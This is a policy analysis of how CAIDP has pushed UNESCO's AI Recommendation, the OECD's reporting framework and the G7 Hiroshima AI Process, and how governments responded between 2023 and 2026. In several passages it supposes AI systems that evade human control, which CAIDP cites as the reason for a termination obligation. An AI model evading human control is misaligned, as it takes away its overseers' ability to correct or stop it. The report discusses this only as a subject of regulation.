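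Saudi Arabia was the only country that CAIDP's first index marked down for not endorsing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It has since completed an assessment of its readiness to apply a recommendation based on human rights. This might be the start of a real change in policy or an easy way to look cooperative, and completing the questionnaire isn't enough to show which.

CAIDP has not been careful to distinguish completing an assessment from implementing the Recommendation. Its press release for the 2025 index said that many countries had implemented the RAM, "signaling progress" on the Recommendation. That claim is defensible, but a month later Yoder and Randolph went further and treated a completed assessment as implementation.

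Their view has some merit, because the Recommendation mentions the RAM and a government that completes one is doing something the text envisages. But completing a questionnaire does not prohibit anything or set up the impact assessments that the Recommendation also calls for. The RAM is better described as preparation. Evidence of implementation would be a law, a budget or a working regulator that resulted from it. If CAIDP wants to reward the assessment, half a point would be about right, with the full point for governments that have acted on the findings.

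### The American withdrawal from UNESCO

On 22 July 2025, the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO. It remains a full member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* counts this as the third American withdrawal and argues that the country will lose its part in international discussions on education, culture and science. Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said she deeply regretted the decision, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025).

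Leaving UNESCO has almost no legal effect on the United States' position under the Recommendation. The text is voluntary and imposes no obligation, and the United States was not a UNESCO member when the members adopted it. American agencies can still use the Recommendation, and CAIDP can still grade the country on it. Leaving UNESCO also does not affect American adherence to the OECD AI Principles.

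The political effect is probably larger. UNESCO can ask its members to report on their progress, but it has much less standing to ask a government that has left. The United States will also have no vote if members decide to revise the text. Axios cites experts who expect China to gain influence in the UN system from the withdrawal. If they are right, that influence could affect how UNESCO interprets the Recommendation's sentence on mass surveillance. Many of the largest AI developers are American, so UNESCO is also losing the government best placed to make them take notice of the Recommendation.

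### Can CAIDP monitor organisations that praise it?

Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, endorsed the index in a statement on CAIDP's website. She called it "an essential tool" and wrote that UNESCO was "proud to partner with CAIDP" for a fair and sustainable technological transition. She mentioned no agreement, money, joint project or division of work, so she probably meant that the two organizations share a purpose and was being polite to an ally. The statement does not show that CAIDP has any formal role in carrying out the Recommendation.

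Several people link CAIDP to the OECD. Min, who chaired the expert group on the principles and the OECD's digital policy committee, sat on CAIDP's board from 2021 to 2023 and has endorsed the index. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the current board, was one of three co-chairs of the group behind the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which closed on the day CAIDP sent its comments on AI risks. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, also a member of the expert group on the principles, contributed to the first two editions of the index.

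Through its ties to the OECD and UNESCO, CAIDP hears about consultations early and can ask people who were present at the drafting what a clause was meant to do. Governments are also more likely to answer an organisation that the OECD and UNESCO take seriously. The field is small enough that a group without such ties would probably have little expertise.

The drawback is that CAIDP has a reason to soften its criticism of its hosts. The evidence that it has done so is mixed. CAIDP was blunt in 2020 about the OECD's reporting on implementation, but it has been much gentler with UNESCO. Yoder and Randolph count a completed RAM as implementation, which makes countries look more advanced and UNESCO's own programme look more successful. There is no evidence that Ramos's praise influenced this choice, and a shortage of better data would explain it just as well.

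A group with access to an institution can still criticize it. OECD Watch, a civil-society network, lobbied for two years for strong OECD guidance on how companies should check for harm from AI. When the guidance came out, OECD Watch wrote in *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI* that it was "disappointed" that the guidance failed to identify many human and environmental risks, but it credited the OECD for its risk-based approach. CAIDP could assess the RAM just as openly by going back to the 15 countries and publishing what each government did with its results.

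## What has CAIDP asked the G7 to do with the Hiroshima AI Process?

CAIDP began lobbying the G7 about AI before the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) existed. CAIDP's earliest listed statement to the G7 is dated 18 May 2022. The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks summit promises, counted no commitments on AI by G7 leaders at that year's summit.

### The requests of 2023

CAIDP tried again on 24 February 2023, three months before the Hiroshima summit. CAIDP's *G7 and Artificial Intelligence* lists the five things it asked the G7 to do:

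1. Renew its backing for AI policies that serve democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights.
2. Establish "actionable standards to measure progress" toward those goals.
3. Reaffirm support for Data Free Flow with Trust, a Japanese initiative to let data cross borders while protecting privacy.
4. Create the secretariat it had promised for that initiative.
5. Give civil society more meaningful opportunities to contribute.

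The second request was the most demanding, because the G7 could meet the first and third by repeating what it had already said. CAIDP also wrote that there was a growing understanding that "red lines" were necessary, and it named facial recognition in public spaces and the scoring of citizens among the controversial uses of AI. But none of its five recommendations called for a ban on either.

On 28 April 2023, CAIDP sent another statement to the G7's digital ministers, who met in Takasaki the next day. The ministers called for faster discussions on governing generative AI, and in May the leaders told them to set up what became HAIP. In their Hiroshima communiqué, the leaders mentioned shared democratic values and promised an "inclusive, multi-stakeholder dialogue" on digital issues. They also supported technical standards for AI, which are written for people who build and test systems and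 don't measure whether the G7 governments are protecting anyone's rights.

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked for tools to monitor how organisations that had volunteered to follow the HAIP code of conduct were applying it. This differed considerably from CAIDP's request because it covered the conduct of companies but not of governments.

### How governments and companies take part

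Japan launched the HAIP Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support "the spirit" of the process. The group had 58 countries and regions in October 2025 and 66 by March 2026. Joining commits a government to very little. Laos and Vietnam, both one-party states, were members by October 2025, so membership is weak evidence of the democratic values that CAIDP wants the G7 to advance. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that 34 members, about half, attended the group's Tokyo meeting in March 2026.

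Companies, international organisations and non-profits can join a parallel Partners' Community. It started in February 2025 with 16 organisations and had 38 by March 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The part of HAIP that produces evidence is the Reporting Framework, which the OECD runs. It tested a first version with 20 organisations in 2024 and opened the scheme on 7 February 2025. An organisation fills in a long questionnaire about its own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo (2026), in *Inside AI risk management*, list seven themes that together cover the code's eleven actions:

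- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting publicly on systems
- governance and handling of incidents
- marking AI-generated content
- research and investment
- "advancing human and global interests"

The first reports came out on 22 April 2025 from 17 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The total for the year was 25.

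The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that OECD staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but "will not assess or verify the substance" of its report. The organisation attests that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD warns readers that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

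The OECD can remove an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. But the OECD does not investigate, so someone else, such as a journalist, a former employee or a group like CAIDP, would probably have to discover the contradiction.

### The revised reporting form

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the form in Paris on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) says the new version is simpler, particularly for small and medium-sized firms, and takes account of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It also separates organisations that develop models from those that build applications or deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, which lets readers count how many organisations report a given practice.

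More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by the time of the launch. Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo counted 31 reports between June and September 2026, so a good many of the pledges had not yet produced one. Reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 will feed into the OECD's next analysis. (Adding the 25 reports from 2025 to the 31 from 2026 would not give the number of participants, because some organisations have probably reported in both years.)

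The pledges came from organisations as varied as OpenAI, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and the online fashion retailer Zalando. The G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced systems, so the number of reports could rise even if few of those developers submit one.

The reports can still be useful. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 described specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. The organisations were describing their own work, presumably in a flattering light, so the gaps in their accounts are more believable than the achievements.

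### CAIDP's membership and the Action Plan

On 2 June 2025, CAIDP told the G7 that it had recently been designated "one of the first" civil-society members of the Friends Group. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications first publicly confirmed CAIDP's involvement almost five months later. Its *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025), dated 29 October, lists CAIDP among ten organisations that had joined the Partners' Community since February. The ministry did not say when each one joined, so CAIDP may well have been invited by June. But the Friends Group itself consists of governments, and CAIDP belongs to the community attached to it. "One of the first" is fair, although SaferAI, a European non-profit that works on AI risk management, was already among the community's 16 founding members.

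The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an Action Plan at the end of its Tokyo meeting. The plan lists voluntary work on governing and deploying AI that members and partners intend to do over the following year. The OECD, Japan and Thailand are to lead workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the Reporting Framework. Singapore is working with Japan to compare the HAIP code with the AI guidance of ASEAN, the association of south-east Asian states. The World Bank and Japan are to run an "AI Academy" for governments. SaferAI planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced AI.

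Several of the companies' entries only describe what they already do. Autodesk, for instance, reported that it had published more than 40 "transparency cards" about AI features in its software.

CAIDP promised a web page on HAIP, a webinar, and coverage on LinkedIn and in its newsletter, which it said had 77,000 subscribers. It has since published the page, which is a useful collection of documents and dates, but its stated purpose is to "amplify achievements and evolution of HAIP". Nobody in the plan, including CAIDP, offered to compare the companies' reports with their conduct, although CAIDP's experience of grading governments would have prepared it well to do so.

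### The requests of June 2025

CAIDP was more critical in its statement to the G7 leaders before their summit in Kananaskis, Canada. Hickok and Rotenberg welcomed HAIP as "critical progress" and described the first company reports as a meaningful step. They then argued that "voluntary commitments will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights", and urged the leaders to turn the HAIP principles into enforceable law. CAIDP made four recommendations:

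1. Ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty.
2. Prohibit AI that violates human rights, and establish a termination obligation for systems that evade human control.
3. Ensure transparency, human oversight and contestability (a way to challenge a decision) for every AI system that affects people's rights.
4. Adopt the recommendations of the G7's data-protection authorities.

Ten days later CAIDP wrote to those authorities. It repeated its requests for red lines and a termination obligation, and asked them to enforce the principles in their earlier statement on AI and children. It also asked for clearer standards for transparency, contestability and human oversight, and for privacy-enhancing technologies under Data Free Flow with Trust.

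CAIDP's concern for fundamental rights and its support for the data-protection authorities had not changed since 2023. The request for ratification was new because there had been no treaty to ratify in 2023. The request for a termination obligation was also new, although the obligation was already in the Universal Guidelines and CAIDP could have recommended it in February 2023. By 2025 CAIDP was also formally requesting red lines, which it had earlier discussed only as background. Its new list for leaders left out most of what it had requested in February 2023: standards to measure progress, more engagement with civil society, and both requests on Data Free Flow with Trust, a subject it took up with the data-protection authorities instead.

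### Should HAIP become law?

The OECD's rules for the Reporting Framework support CAIDP's argument. A company can decline to report, describe its practices too favorably, or stop reporting, and lose at most its listing. The framework also gives no right to an explanation or a remedy to a person wrongly refused a loan by an AI system.

The case for a voluntary code rests on the differences between G7 members' AI laws. The EU has a broad, binding AI law, for example, while the United States has no equivalent federal law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared AI regulation across the G7 in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* and found that national frameworks were highly compatible with the code's principles. A company can therefore use the code as a common reference in countries whose laws differ, and governments can support it without first agreeing on how much to regulate.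 A binding G7 standard would need that agreement and would probably fail or end up very weak.

The two legal scholars, however, think the G7 should go beyond a code. They propose steps for turning its principles into policies at the G7 level, so they disagree with CAIDP more about the method than the goal.

There is also some evidence that voluntary reporting and binding law can work together. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) describes how CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the revised HAIP form with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. CeSIA found that 80% of the HAIP questions refer to requirements that the EU rules cover. Of those questions, 58% aligned strongly or partially with the EU rules, a little under half of the whole form. A company that has prepared evidence for European regulators can reuse much of it for HAIP, which has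 the advantage that its reports are public.

CAIDP is right that HAIP cannot protect rights by itself. Its proposal to turn the HAIP principles into law is less convincing, because they were not written for that purpose. A legislature could require independent testing or incident reports, but it is hard to see how a court would enforce a promise to "give priority" to research on climate change. Enacting the code as it stands would also not give people the means to challenge decisions that CAIDP wants, because none of its eleven actions provides one. The Council of Europe treaty and national laws are better suited to most of CAIDP's requests. For HAIP itself, CAIDP could have more modestly asked governments to require reports from the largest developers and to pay someone to check a sample of the answers.

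### What the G7 did in 2025

The G7 leaders met two weeks after CAIDP's statement and adopted the *Leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity* (G7, 2025), in which they committed to "better drive innovation and adoption" of secure, responsible and trustworthy AI. They did not take up ratification of the treaty, red lines or a termination obligation. They supported a "human-centric approach" in general terms but set no transparency or oversight standard for systems that affect people's rights. They also promised to help small businesses adopt AI that respects personal data, but did not adopt the privacy authorities' recommendations.

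CAIDP had asked for HAIP to become a set of legal duties, but the leaders made it part of a programme to get more companies to use AI. Their statement launched an AI Adoption Roadmap for businesses, and the G7 planned to draw on HAIP's results to increase business and consumer confidence in the technology.

The G7 leaders did show interest in AI at Kananaskis. The G7 Research Group counted 47 commitments on the subject, 36% of all the commitments the leaders made there. The group contrasts these with the 2018 Charlevoix summit, where 21 of the 24 AI commitments dealt with risks.

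Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* shared CAIDP's disappointment. It argued that members could have built on the existing code by agreeing to joint research into evaluating AI capabilities and to coordinated disclosure by AI companies. The leaders did not take those steps either, though they would have been much easier to accept than a treaty.

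The data-protection authorities came closer to what CAIDP wanted. Their statement of 19 June focused on building privacy into new technologies and protecting children (G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, 2025). In a communiqué from the same month, published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, they planned practical steps on Data Free Flow with Trust. Both subjects were on CAIDP's list, but the authorities had been working on them for years, and CAIDP had written only a week earlier. A duty to shut down AI systems that escape human control is largely outside their field, because they enforce privacy law, which applies to such a system only if it processes personal data.

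At their December meeting in Montréal, G7 digital ministers recognised the Reporting Framework as a source of transparency "through voluntary actions by AI providers" and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. The tick-boxes in the 2026 form partly address this request. The ministers wanted to improve HAIP as a voluntary scheme and showed no sign of wanting to replace it with law.

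### What the G7 did in 2026

CAIDP sent recommendations to the French presidency on 2 February 2026. The four requests it described as core did not include ratification of the treaty, but they did include a revised request on termination. In 2025 CAIDP had wanted a general duty to shut down systems that evade human control. In 2026 it asked for "termination mechanisms for unacceptable risks" in the AI that governments buy. This covers fewer systems, but it was a more realistic request because a government can put such a clause in a contract without any international agreement.

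G7 digital ministers then issued a declaration in Paris on 29 May (G7, 2026), and G7 leaders adopted the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (G7, 2026) in Evian on 17 June.

| CAIDP's request in February 2026 | Closest match in the two G7 texts |
|---|---|
| Ground AI governance in fundamental rights, meaningful human control and democratic accountability | Ministers affirmed "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" with a human-centric approach. They mentioned human rights only in the section on protecting minors online. |
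| Promote genuine privacy-enhancing technologies | No match. Ministers restated their commitment to Data Free Flow with Trust. |
| Increase cooperation among AI supervisors, with mandatory human-rights impact assessments and independent oversight of high-risk systems | Ministers planned talks on making risk-assessment frameworks easier to compare. Leaders asked cybersecurity experts to share more information. Neither made anything mandatory. |
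| Base public procurement of AI on human rights, with enforceable safeguards and termination mechanisms | Ministers supported procurement guidelines that promote transparency, fairness and accountability. They did not mention termination. |

Of the requests on this list, the one on procurement came closest to succeeding. But the ministers presented the guidelines as a way of "accelerating AI adoption" across government, so they took up CAIDP's topic largely for a different purpose.

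The ministers commended HAIP's revised reporting form and welcomed the Action Plan, which includes CAIDP's three small projects. The leaders did not mention HAIP in their Evian statement. In a short passage on AI, they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss its risks and opportunities, including the implications for productivity and jobs.

CAIDP's 2023 request for more engagement with civil society has also had little success. In Paris the ministers thanked the G7's official groups for business, technology companies, young people, trade unions and think tanks, "among others". They did not name the Civil 7, the group for civil-society organisations. CAIDP had joined one of its working groups in 2023. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google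 DeepMind, attended a working session with the leaders at Evian.

Bitter also describes a shutdown just before the summit. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models, citing national security, and the company switched them off worldwide without advance notice. Even without a termination obligation, a government can evidently get a leading model shut down. But the order depended on one government's view of its own security, and it left the other G7 members worried about their dependence on American AI. CAIDP's 2025 version of the obligation would have applied when humans lost control of a system, a more principled trigger that every G7 government could have agreed on in advance.
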